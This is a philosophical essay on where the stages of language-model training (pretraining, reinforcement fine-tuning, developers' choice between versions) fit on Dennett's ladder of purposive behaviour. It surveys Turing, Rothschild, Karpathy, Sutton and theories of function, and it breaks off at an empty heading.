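# Whether the lower rungs of purposive behaviour lie in an AI system's training rather than in the deployed network

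## The ladder of purposive behaviour and the making of a language model

Purposive behaviour aims at an outcome. Its effects help explain why it occurs, and it can succeed or fail. Spiders spin webs because webs catch flies, and a web that catches nothing has failed. A landslide also has effects, but they don't explain why it happens.

Purposive behaviour comes about in more than one way. A spider inherits its web-spinning, a rat that runs straight to the food in a maze learned the route by trying corridors, and a person planning a journey compares routes before leaving home. Ladders of purposive behaviour usually put natural selection on the bottom rung, trial-and-error learning above it and foresight above that.

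Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to place in these orderings. Each is built around a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns text into predictions about what comes next. Developers adjust the weights during training and usually fix them before releasing the model. If anything like selection or trial and error shaped the model's behaviour, most of it happened before release. It is therefore unclear whether the purposes in that behaviour belong to the deployed network or to the training that produced it.

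### Four kinds of creature

A widely used ordering comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed it out of a concern about circular explanation. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1975) insisted that psychology must not explain intelligence by something already intelligent, such as a wise Creator or a clever little man controlling the brain. He cited natural selection as a theory that avoids this mistake. It is the clearest case of generate-and-test, a process that produces variants, tests them against a standard and keeps those that do well. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, reads Dennett as holding that some process of this kind underlies every adaptive improvement, whatever the timescale.

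In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) arranged several versions of the process as floors of a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". These floors are the rungs of the ladder. Darwinian creatures occupy the ground floor. Mutation and recombination of genes produce slightly different organisms, and those with better designs survive the test of their environment and leave more descendants. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, who apply the scheme to language models in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), give the web-spinning spider as an example. A poor web design disappears because the spiders that spin it leave fewer young, and no spider needs to notice the difference. Godfrey-Smith notes that spiders can learn that one event predicts another, so the label "Darwinian" suits the web-spinning better than the whole animal.

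Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, can change within one lifetime. The animal tries various actions. When one turns out well, a reward signal makes the animal more likely to repeat it, and a bad result makes it less likely. For example, a rat that turns left in a maze and finds food turns left more often afterwards. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) traces the signal to the rung below. Animals inherit their reinforcers, and an animal born with reward and punishment reversed would be doomed. Natural selection therefore sets the standard for what counts as a good or bad result in trial and error.

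Godfrey-Smith adds that in trial-and-error learning, the result of an action has to change the animal's dispositions, so that it acts differently the next time. Pulling back from a shock, or carrying on while a reward lasts, is not enough. He also separates trial-and-error learning from classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food. An animal with classical conditioning alone could learn that food follows the press of a lever, but that knowledge would not lead it to press. Drawing on a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Perry, Barron and Cheng, he says trial-and-error learning has been reported in bees, crabs and crickets but not in spiders or wasps, though that may only be because nobody ran the right experiment.

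Trial and error is risky because an early error can kill. Popperian creatures reduce the risk by testing possible actions internally and discarding the worst before they move. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The inner test works only if the animal carries information about the world, inherited or acquired, in a form that can rule actions out. This information need not be a miniature copy of the world. Dennett counts a pilot who has only read a book about emergencies as just as Popperian as one who has rehearsed them in a flight simulator. He includes mammals, birds, reptiles and fish among Popperian creatures. A fish would qualify by using what it perceives to sort its options before acting.

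Godfrey-Smith thinks that this sets the bar too low. If any filter on first moves that draws on experience is enough, classical conditioning qualifies, and the third rung reduces to something much simpler. On his stricter reading, the creature must work out what would happen if it acted and choose accordingly. Humans do this, but he thinks it is unclear whether any other animal does, though some mammals and birds might. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a response to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) allowed for intermediate cases, such as the rat that learns in a single trial to avoid an ominous smell. The rat has a crude substitute for a model of the world, and an experimenter can easily fool it. Whether a system has reached this rung can therefore depend on the standard used, because a first move that beats chance meets the loose standard, while the strict one requires something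 inside the system that evaluates consequences.

Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are on the highest floor and use tools that others have made. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors, which makes its user more capable because of the design somebody else put into it. Words are such tools for thinking, and they improve both the options a creature can come up with and the tests it can apply to them. Chimpanzees show the beginnings of this when they fish for termites with prepared sticks, which only some communities do. Dennett reserves the full version for humans, because only they have acquired, through language, methods from millions of other brains. The last step up the tower is science, in which people do generate-and-test deliberately and in public.

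Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" when he introduced it. In *Kinds of Minds* he doubted that the floors match distinct periods of evolutionary history, and in his comment on Clatterbuck he described the four creatures as cartoons of real minds. So a system that fits no floor neatly is not very puzzling in itself.

### Two meanings of "rung"

A rung can be a process or a capacity of an individual. In *Selection by consequences*, Skinner (1984) described three processes, natural selection, the conditioning of individuals and the evolution of cultures, as successive forms of one causal pattern found only in living things and in machines that living things make. Dennett's tower orders creatures, and those above the ground floor are placed according to what they can do.

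The two readings already differ on the lowest rung. Natural selection takes place in a population over many generations. No single spider undergoes it, and a purely Darwinian creature is a product of that process that cannot itself adapt. On the next rung, adaptation happens within the individual, so a rat that learned its route by trial and error can normally learn another.

Suppose, though, that a rat learns a maze and then suffers an injury that leaves its memory of the route intact but destroys its ability to learn anything further. The rat still runs to the food. On the process reading, the second rung explains this behaviour, because past rewards produced the route. On the capacity reading, the rat is no longer on the second rung, because if the food is moved, it will keep running to the old place for the rest of its life. The two readings seldom give different results for ordinary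 animals, but they do for a network whose weights were fixed after reward-based training.

A creature may be able to stand on several rungs at once. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, calls Skinnerian creatures a subset of Darwinian ones and Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset", which puts a human being in all four classes. Godfrey-Smith prefers this nested version, though he finds that Dennett mostly writes as if the classes excluded one another. Nesting is also more useful for artificial systems, since different processes may produce different parts of one system's behaviour.

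Dennett also gave a reason not to care much about the boundary between the lower rungs. In *Kinds of Minds*, he discussed artificial networks that start out more or less randomly wired and change with the reinforcement they encounter, and he endorsed Skinner's point that it makes little difference where natural selection's shaping stops and individual training starts. This is plausible as an account of where good design comes from, but less so as an account of what an individual can do, because shaping that ended before the individual began to act cannot depend on how its actions turn out.

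### How developers make a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights determine those probabilities. A modern model has hundreds of billions of weights, and they start at random values, so at first the output is noise.

**Pretraining** adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts existing text. Developers feed in a passage and, at each position, compare the network's probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty at that position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. For a passage of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and weights *w*, the total is

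$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the network gave the true token a probability of 0.02, the loss at that token is about 3.9; at 0.03 it would be about 3.5. The backpropagation algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe this as the standard method for OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and the models that followed. They say a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text without a break. They got that figure by asking ChatGPT, though 300 billion tokens at 200 a minute gives nearly the same result.

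The text varies most visibly from step to step. The weights also change, but there is normally only one set of them, and no rival networks compete to survive. (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro nevertheless count each step as a small mutation and the whole as evolution, which needs a separate argument.) The loss scores the network's predictions, and the adjusted weights are kept. The network's outputs don't affect the text it receives next. Whichever token it favoured, the next position uses the real text, so a bad guess changes the weights but not the passage. The one qualification is that the collected text may include writing by earlier models, in which case one model's outputs affect another's training.

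After pretraining, a network continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore usually train it further on example conversations, using the same predictive method, before training it with rewards.

**Reinforcement fine-tuning** trains the model on its own writing. Developers have the model answer a prompt, often several times. The answers differ because the program picks each token at random, weighted by the network's probabilities. Each answer then gets a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two or more answers they prefer, and developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, because it can score far more answers than people could read. In mathematics and programming, scoring is often simpler, because a program can check the final number or run the code against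 tests. The update makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. If three of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the network becomes slightly more likely to write answers like those three.

Here the variants are the sampled answers. These are usually discarded, but the change in the weights lasts, and it changes the model's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions. The model's outputs now affect its later inputs, at least within a single attempt. Each token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the task involves a web browser or a command line, the result depends on the model's previous action. But the prompts usually come from a collection that people prepared, and a poor answer to one prompt does not change which prompt comes next.

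Both stages take place within a slower cycle, **developer iteration**. Developers try different mixtures of text, network designs and scoring rules, and save intermediate copies of the weights as they go. They choose which version to keep based on test results, running costs, trial users' reactions and commercial judgement. Sometimes they keep a set of weights and train it further. At other times they keep only the data, the code and what they learned from failures, and start a new network from random values. One version's outputs can affect the next, because user complaints prompt revisions, and conversations or model-written examples may go into later training data.

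Unlike natural selection, this cycle involves foresight. Dennett contrasts an intelligent designer, who knows the task in advance, with evolution, which finds means and ends together by saving whatever looks like local progress. Developers do at least part of the designer's job, but they regularly learn what a version does only by building and testing it, so they fit the contrast less neatly than a bridge designer would.

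Deployment normally ends the adjustment of the weights, so every new conversation starts from the same weights whatever happened in the last one. The context, which is the text the network currently has as input, does change. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and results from tools. The network produces a token, the program appends it to the context, and the network computes the next token from the longer text. The model's outputs therefore affect its input at every step, and they also affect it through the responses of people and tools. Sampling still produces variation, but no score changes the weights, and whatever survives of a conversation survives as text, either in the context or in notes that the surrounding software saves. Models do behave differently depending on what that text contains, which researchers call in-context learning. Whether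 this can amount to trial and error is a question for experiments.

### Whose purposes

Dennett argues that a machine can have purposes of its own even though people made it. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the hibernation capsule. Nobody can foresee four centuries of dangers, so the robot has to form subsidiary goals of its own, and some of these may end up working against the sleeper. Dennett says that anyone who thinks the robot's purposes are really its maker's must take the same view of people, because human bodies stand in the same relation to the genes they evolved to preserve. He recommends accepting that both people and the robot have real purposes. The robot, however, acts and revises its goals in the same body. With a language model, most of the revising happens in the training pipeline, meaning everything that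 shapes the weights, from pretraining to the developers' choices between versions, and most of the acting happens after that.

Suppose human raters prefer answers that apologise, and after training a model apologises whenever a user complains. The model now apologises because apologies earned high scores. The behaviour therefore has the form of something done for a result, and the question is what has the purpose.

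The aim might belong to the deployed network. The apology would then serve an aim that the network now has, and the history of ratings would matter only as the cause of that aim. A defender of this answer has to explain how a network can have an aim when its weights no longer change in response to whether the aim is met.

The lower rungs of purposive behaviour might lie in the training pipeline, which produced variants, registered their scores and adjusted in response. The deployed network would then only carry out the result, as a spider carries out its inherited design. But users never interact with the pipeline, and much of it consists of people with purposes of their own.

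The bearer might instead be the network and the pipeline together, with the network acting and the pipeline correcting it, much as a single rat acts and corrects itself. This combined system would reach more rungs of the ladder than the frozen network could alone. But it would also include raters, engineers and several years of work, and anyone who proposes it has to give a reason for treating all of that as one agent.

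## Theoretical proposals for which training stage fills which rung

Whether a network and its training fill the ladder together depends on which stage of training belongs on which rung. Several authors have proposed conflicting answers. The oldest is Alan Turing's. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he advised engineers to build a machine with something like a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to program an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could imitate it easily.

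Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He set out the likeness to evolution as three equations:

- structure of the child machine = hereditary material
- changes to the child machine = mutation
- judgement of the experimenter = natural selection

He thought this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

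On this scheme, the bottom rung is what developers do between one version of a model and the next. Teaching is one rung up, and Turing wanted part of it to work by reward and punishment. A punishment signal should make whatever the machine did shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal should make it more likely. He added that this did not assume the machine had feelings. He also saw that such teaching is slow, because a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. This still applies to language models. In pretraining, every token of text corrects the network's prediction at that position, whereas in reinforcement fine-tuning a thousand-token answer may receive a single score.

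Turing's child machine did its own learning. In the BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) again expected an intelligent machine to learn from experience, probably with an outside educator choosing some of the experiences. Under this proposal, the machine could keep learning after the lessons end, whereas a language model usually stops learning when it is released.

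### Training as evolution

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro place the bottom rung in training, on linguistic grounds. Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that children are born with a Universal Grammar, which lets them master a language from limited evidence. Some critics reply that language models master grammar without one, so children might too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro answer that training is a fast kind of evolution. A trained model's grammar would then correspond to what a child is born with, and would be no evidence of what a child can learn.

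They illustrate this with a Dutch contraction. Dutch speakers shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *da's* in *dat is goed* ("that is good"), but not at the end of *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). Nobody teaches children the difference, and on the evolutionary account nobody teaches it to a network either. Weight settings that allow the contraction in the wrong place predict Dutch text slightly worse, and training gradually eliminates them. The text acts as the environment, and prediction error determines which settings survive. The amount of text is also closer in scale to evolutionary time than to a childhood.

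The last comparison is weak, because somebody who read for thousands of years would be a very slow learner but still a single one. There is also a tension over what counts as inherited. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call the network's architecture (its fixed layout of layers and connections) a "digital genome" that limits what training can find, and they compare it to Universal Grammar. But if the architecture is the genome, then the weights are what the individual acquires, and training looks like a childhood.

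The environment is also unusual, as they point out. It consists of human writing, and humans are on the top floor of Dennett's tower. In nature, the creatures on the bottom floor came first and had none above them to copy. A network in pretraining can copy plans, proofs and apologies from people who already had purposes, so evolution is a poor guide to how much the network had to discover for itself.

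Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro offer a test of their view. If they are right, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data but struggle, as people do, with an invented language that breaks the rules of Universal Grammar. The second prediction is more informative. Learning an unfamiliar language easily would not show whether the model's training resembles evolution or learning, because someone who has learned forty languages also finds the next one easier.

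Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro deal with human feedback in one sentence, as an extra filter that "parallels sexual selection in biology", where the preferences of potential mates affect which animals reproduce. The parallel is partly right, since raters' tastes now affect what persists and prediction is no longer the only test. But a peacock whose tail fails to attract a mate does not grow a better one as a result, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning changes the same network that gave the bad answer. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro deny that the model is an agent that receives rewards for its actions. That is reasonable for pretraining, but much less so for a stage that consists of scoring the model's own outputs.

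### Selection among models

Like Turing, the linguist Emmanuel Chemla and the philosopher Ryan Nefdt compare natural selection with people's choices between machines. Their paper *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes language models as products of a "dual optimization". Gradient descent optimizes each model during training, a process researchers usually compare with a child's acquisition of language. The second optimization happens when makers and users choose between models. Companies keep the models that serve their goals, and researchers do follow-up work on the models that score best on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Chemla and Nefdt reckon that thousands of laboratories and start-ups, each testing dozens or hundreds of models a year, have tried out millions. Well-known models such as BERT, Llama and GPT-4 are therefore survivors of this selection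 rather than a random sample of possible learners.

The total is a rough guess, and many of those millions must have been near-copies of one another. Still, the variants compete and some of them disappear, which does not normally happen with the successive settings of one network's weights.

Chemla and Nefdt also show how a measurement can turn into a selection pressure. Linguists once used certain complex constructions, such as questions that move a word to the front of the sentence, to challenge language models. When some models passed, people took the result as proof that the technology worked. The constructions that models still fail on become the next targets. A benchmark can exert this pressure even if no developer trains on it, as long as models that do badly on it get less attention and fewer successors.

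Chemla and Nefdt's proposal leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they set aside in a footnote. This is the training stage that most resembles trial and error, and the one where the present question is most pressing.

Chemla and Nefdt agree with van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro that the success of language models is no argument against an innate grammar, but for incompatible reasons. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro treat training as evolution, whereas Chemla and Nefdt treat it as learning and locate evolution in the selection among models. Their agreement is therefore no evidence for either assignment. Chemla and Nefdt also argue that even models trained on ordinary human languages partly learn languages that are impossible for humans. This suggests that the models' biases differ from ours, which counts against van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's prediction.

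### Training as conditioning

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild puts both training stages above the bottom rung. In *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft, Rothschild (2026) asks what the success of AI would imply about human learning if AI systems were good models of it. His answer supports a modest associationism, the view that learning is largely the gradual adjustment of associations in light of experience. He links classical conditioning to training networks to predict the next token, and he treats reinforcement learning as the closest relative in AI of operant conditioning, or trial-and-error learning.

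The link between classical conditioning and pretraining is more than verbal. An influential account of conditioning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, says that an association changes in proportion to the error in the animal's prediction:

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here *V* is the strength of the association between one signal, such as a bell, and the food. *V*total is the prediction from all the signals present, λ is what actually arrived, and α sets the speed of learning. When the food is fully expected, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing new. In pretraining, the network gives every possible next token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss pushes the score of each token *k* in proportion to

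$$y_k - p_k$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gave the token, and *y* is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. If the true token had a probability of 0.02, the push on its score is 0.98 upwards. A wrong token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.5 downwards. The network is far more complicated than a list of associations, but the correction has the same form. Rothschild quotes Robert Rescorla, one of the two psychologists behind the model, who noticed in 1988 that a learning rule for simple networks was virtually identical to his own.

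Dennett's tower has no floor for classical conditioning, but Godfrey-Smith adds one. He calls its occupants Humean creatures, after David Hume, who described how ideas that occur together come to prompt one another. Even the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, is one of them. Taken at face value, surveys of animal learning suggest that every kind of animal that learns by trial and error can also be classically conditioned, but that some animals that can be classically conditioned don't learn by trial and error. A Humean rung suits pretraining rather well, since pretraining teaches the network to predict rather than to bring about outcomes. Developers also follow the order that Godfrey-Smith's survey suggests, applying rewards to a network that can already predict.

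The boundary above this rung is not sharp. Godfrey-Smith cites the neurobiologist Björn Brembs, who thinks that most cases of associative learning can be described either way, because an animal may associate the experience of pressing a lever with the arrival of food. Rothschild finds a similar mixture in game-playing programs, where trial and error often includes prediction. A program that learns chess by winning and losing gets very little feedback, since one result follows a long series of moves. Many such programs therefore learn to predict how promising a position is, with the final result or their own later estimates as the correct answer, and use those predictions to help choose moves.

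Rothschild distinguishes the slow adjustment of the weights during training from the fast processing that a trained network does when it works through a problem, and he says that what training produces "is not itself associationist". His proposal therefore places training on the ladder but leaves open where the deployed network belongs.

### Karpathy and Sutton

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer, "is not something that happens in nature" (quoted by Rothschild). He gave the example of squirrels, which learn all about the world without going to school. Sutton wants machines to learn as he thinks squirrels do, by acting, observing the results and changing in response, with no separate training phase before deployment.

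Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that animals do not start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth, before it has had time to learn by trial and error, because evolution prepared it. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate internet text until it is good enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Karpathy therefore called pretraining a "crappy evolution". When he appeared on the same podcast in October, Patel objected that evolution passes on ways of acquiring knowledge more than knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining supplies both, and that the stored knowledge may even hold the networks back.

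Rothschild thinks Sutton is probably right about supervised learning in its literal form, because animals don't find labelled examples in nature. But they may be able to construct their own. On one theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and the input that arrives next serves as the correct answer. Dopamine signals also track errors in predicted reward, much as the game-playing programs do.

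Karpathy and Sutton are partly talking about different rungs. Karpathy explains how a system could get its starting point from a process outside it, while Sutton complains about what is missing afterwards. One can accept Karpathy's comparison and still agree with Sutton that a deployed model lacks something a squirrel has.

The table shows where each proposal puts the three stages. A dash means that the proposal does not place that stage.

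| Proposal | Pretraining | Reinforcement fine-tuning | Choice between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | – | Trial-and-error learning | Natural selection |
| van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | Natural selection | Sexual selection | – |
| Chemla and Nefdt | Individual learning | – | Natural selection |
| Rothschild | Classical conditioning | Trial-and-error learning | – |
| Karpathy | A poor substitute for evolution | Learning that builds on it | – |
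| Sutton | No counterpart in animals | – | – |

(Turing of course knew nothing of reinforcement fine-tuning. His entry refers to teaching by reward and punishment.)

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as one individual. For Turing and Rothschild, a single machine persists through its training, so the changes it undergoes are learning. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro count every update as a small generational step, which in effect makes each setting of the weights a new organism. Observing the updates more closely would not settle this, because both sides accept the same description of them. The first way of counting seems more natural. Parents can have several offspring that differ and compete, whereas an update normally overwrites the old weights with one new set. (Whether a gradient step could still be selection in a strict sense is a mathematical question.)

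### Inner stand-ins for outer selection

The stages can also be compared by what does the selecting, and on behalf of what. Dennett discussed this kind of selection in a paper on the Law of Effect, first read in 1974. The law is a behaviourist principle that, roughly, people and animals repeat actions that brought a reward. Behaviourists applied it to outward behaviour, which is too narrow because people often do something sensible the first time, without having been rewarded for it before. Dennett nevertheless claimed that any adequate and complete psychology must use some version of the law. He proposed that possible actions are tested inside the brain, against an inner environment whose standards come from evolution or earlier learning.

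The American psychologist Donald Campbell called such inner testers vicarious selectors. His last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), reprinted what he called his "dogma" of 1960, that every gain in the fit between a system and its surroundings comes from blind variation and selective retention. "Blind" here means only that the variants go beyond what is already known, so nothing guarantees which will succeed. Some processes shorten the work, but they contain knowledge gained through earlier blind variation. They also use blind variation and selective retention themselves, with less at stake than an animal's life. For example, a blind person who explores the pavement with a cane finds the kerb without falling off it.

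Reward is a selector of this kind. The preface to Campbell's paper quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, as saying that the rules of learning "select behaviors on behalf of natural selection". Sweetness, for example, brings an animal back to ripe fruit, so this behaviour can be selected without the animal having to starve. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, describes Campbell's selectors as a nested hierarchy, because a retained selector can itself vary and be selected by another.

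The reward model used in fine-tuning has much in common with such a selector. It contains previously collected knowledge about raters' preferences, and it shortens the work of judging the variants, which here are the sampled answers. The selection is also nested, because the reward model stands in for the raters, the raters stand in for future users, and developers may replace a reward model whose scores lead to a disappointing product.

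Campbell's account also suggests how such a stand-in can go wrong. He compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street scene. The picture depends partly on the street and partly on the size and colour of the stones, and finer stones reduce the stones' influence without removing it. A reward model's scores likewise depend partly on what raters like and partly on what that kind of network can detect. If raters mostly preferred thorough answers and thorough answers were mostly long, the reward model might come to favour length, just as a taste for sweetness can lead people to favour saccharin, which has no food value.

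But a sweet tooth is part of the animal and shapes its habits for life, whereas a reward model is normally a separate network that developers do not release with the product. It is a vicarious selector in the training pipeline and plays no further part once the network is deployed. The trained network may have acquired its own standards and use them to reject bad drafts, but that would be a different selector, and evidence for it would have to come from the network's behaviour or internal workings.

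### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

A spider is complete even though the natural selection that shaped its species took place outside it. Likewise, if pretraining is the counterpart of natural selection, it does not matter that it took place outside the deployed network and ended before anyone used it. Fixed weights also fit this rung, because a purely Darwinian creature cannot learn during its lifetime.

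Animals do their own trial-and-error learning. A rat's brain, for example, contains the machinery that turns a result into a new disposition. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the network produces answers, but a separate program uses their scores to update the network's weights. Developers disconnect that program before release. The mismatch between animals and language models therefore starts at the second rung, and external training alone is not enough to produce it.

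This argument depends on what goes on the bottom rung. It works if pretraining is the counterpart of evolution, as Karpathy suggests. It also works if the bottom rung is the choice between versions, which happens outside any model. But if Rothschild is right that pretraining is a form of conditioning, the misfit starts earlier, because a conditioned animal does its own learning, as Pavlov's dogs did. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro could avoid the misfit altogether by treating reinforcement fine-tuning as evolution too, but they would then have to explain why a process in which a system acts, gets a result and changes its own later behaviour is not trial and error.

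Where the learning machinery is located is a separate question from how long it stays connected. Suppose surgeons moved the part of a rat's brain that handles reward into a box on a shelf, linked to the rest by radio. The rat would still learn its maze, so the location of the machinery seems to matter little. If the surgeons then switched off the radio, the rat would keep its habits but acquire no more in this way. Similarly, during fine-tuning, the network and the program that updates it can reasonably count together as a trial-and-error learner. After release, the network keeps what that learner acquired but can no longer acquire more through its weights.

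### Whether a model gets its reward

*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, challenges even that limited claim, objecting to the idea that reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive. In the basic method, the score for an attempt goes to the training program and is never an input to the network. The essay compares this to breeding dogs. A breeder who keeps choosing dogs that sit when told will eventually get a dog that sits on command, without ever giving any dog a biscuit.

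If the comparison holds, reinforcement fine-tuning moves down to the bottom rung. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro would be right to treat human feedback as selection, and nothing in a model's training would correspond to the rat's learning.

Some commenters on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* reply that a dog's brain does not get the biscuit either, since the biscuit goes to the stomach. Signals from the tongue and nose cause the brain to release chemicals that change it so that sitting becomes more likely. A gradient step changes a network in a broadly similar way. The commenter who made this point added that training a dog with biscuits is a better comparison than breeding dogs, because ordinary training improves a single network while breeding needs many dogs.

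The discussion also includes an example meant to support the breeding picture. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. The breeding picture explains this, since training favoured any rule that led to the coin, including "always go right". But a commenter imagined a dog that gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the answer to a calculus question, where the answer is always six. The dog would learn to put its paw on six. We would therefore expect the same mistake whether training works through incentives or selection, so the example doesn't support one account over the other.

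Methods also differ in how close the score comes to the network. Some systems include a part that learns to predict reward, and it may share weights with the part that chooses actions. Others plan ahead using predicted rewards, and in one design, the decision transformer, the desired reward is an input. The essay accepts that its argument does not cover every case, but maintains that in the methods closest to the basic one, the part that chooses actions never receives the reward as an input. A language model that writes a program and runs the tests complicates the argument further, because the test results enter its context during the attempt and may later determine its score.

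Reinforcement fine-tuning still belongs on the second rung, even though the essay is right that a system can change through reward without having reward as its aim. Under the Law of Effect, rewarded actions become more frequent whether or not the animal represents the reward or wants it. Turing's definition of a reward signal has the same form. An animal that sits because it expects a biscuit is doing something more advanced, since it acts on a prediction about what sitting will bring. The essay shows that basic reinforcement learning lacks this kind of expectation, which Skinnerian creatures do not need.

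The reply about brains works less well against the other half of the asymmetry. One commenter argued that a brain is also replaced at every moment by a slightly altered version of itself, so there is no reason to say that a person "sees" a reward and a model doesn't. Another answered that a brain carries forward memories of what it perceived, thought and did, so its next state contains much information about its last one. In reinforcement learning, what the model did in one attempt affects the next mainly through a score and a small change in the weights, which is a much noisier channel. The difference is one of degree, and a long context narrows it within a single attempt.

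The larger difference appears when the rewards stop. A dog that no longer gets biscuits for sitting may keep doing it for years because obedience has become pleasant in itself, or it may gradually give up and learn to beg from the neighbours. In both cases, its brain still registers the results of sitting. A deployed model's weights don't change until developers train it again, even if its apologies begin to annoy users.

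## Philosophical arguments that training gives a network functions or goals

A heart is for pumping blood, and many philosophers think it owes this purpose to the natural selection that shaped hearts in the past. That selection took place before any living heart began to beat. Natural selection does nothing to correct a particular heart that pumps badly, but pumping is still that heart's purpose. If these philosophers are right, a deployed network might owe its purposes to its training, even though the training has ended and the network's weights no longer respond to results.

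### Functions that come from history

According to the selected-effects theory, the function of a part is the effect for which selection kept parts of that kind. The function of hearts is to pump blood, because pumping helped earlier animals to survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help those animals, so it isn't a function. A heart therefore malfunctions if it doesn't pump, but not if it pumps silently.

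In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A counterexample from Christopher Boorse shows that this definition is too broad. Gas leaking from a hose poisons anyone who tries to repair it, so the leak persists because of this effect, but poisoning repairers is not its function. Defenders of the selected-effects theory, such as Ruth Millikan and Justin Garson, require a history of selection, which the leak lacks. Millikan also used functions to explain how a creature can misrepresent the world. A frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, since the behaviour persisted in its ancestors because it caught flies.

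Natural selection is too slow to give a function to something an animal learned recently, so Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of representation adds other sources of function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets out the three sources Shea recognises. A disposition may persist because of natural selection, because it helps an individual organism survive, or because feedback reinforced it. Each of these gives a reason to call some outcomes successes and others accidents.

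The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies the idea to artificial networks. In the pattern he describes, which covers both selection and learning, an entity with changeable features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect that environment, and feedback determines which features stay. In natural selection the entity is a population and the features are traits, while in training the entity is a system such as a network and the features include combinations of weights. If part of a network tracks open brackets in computer code, and training preserved this arrangement because it improved predictions, then tracking brackets is that part's function, and it malfunctions when it miscounts them.

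This makes functions fairly easy to acquire. Pretraining and reinforcement fine-tuning can both supply them, and neither requires competing networks. But a heart has a function without being an agent, so a network whose parts have functions may still have no goals.

### Dretske's conditions for action

Butlin starts from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's account, an output of type *B* is an action if it comes about in the following way:

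- Internal states of some type *R* correlate with a feature *E* of the environment.
- The system learns to produce *B* when it is in an *R* state.
- It learns this partly because *R* states correlate with *E*.

A bird learning to eat red pellets illustrates Dretske's view. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them tasty, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so the bird now uses the state as a sign of them. Dretske would say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it and pecks because it thinks so.

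Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning must set up the connection when evolution or a designer could. Butlin grants Dretske the point so that he can concentrate on another problem, though he gives some reasons for it. Without the learning condition, a thermostat would qualify as an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. On Dretske's view, then, the bottom rung of the ladder never produces agents by itself.

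Dretske also thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because he believed that intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial comes from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had written about networks that learn.

### An image classifier and a game player

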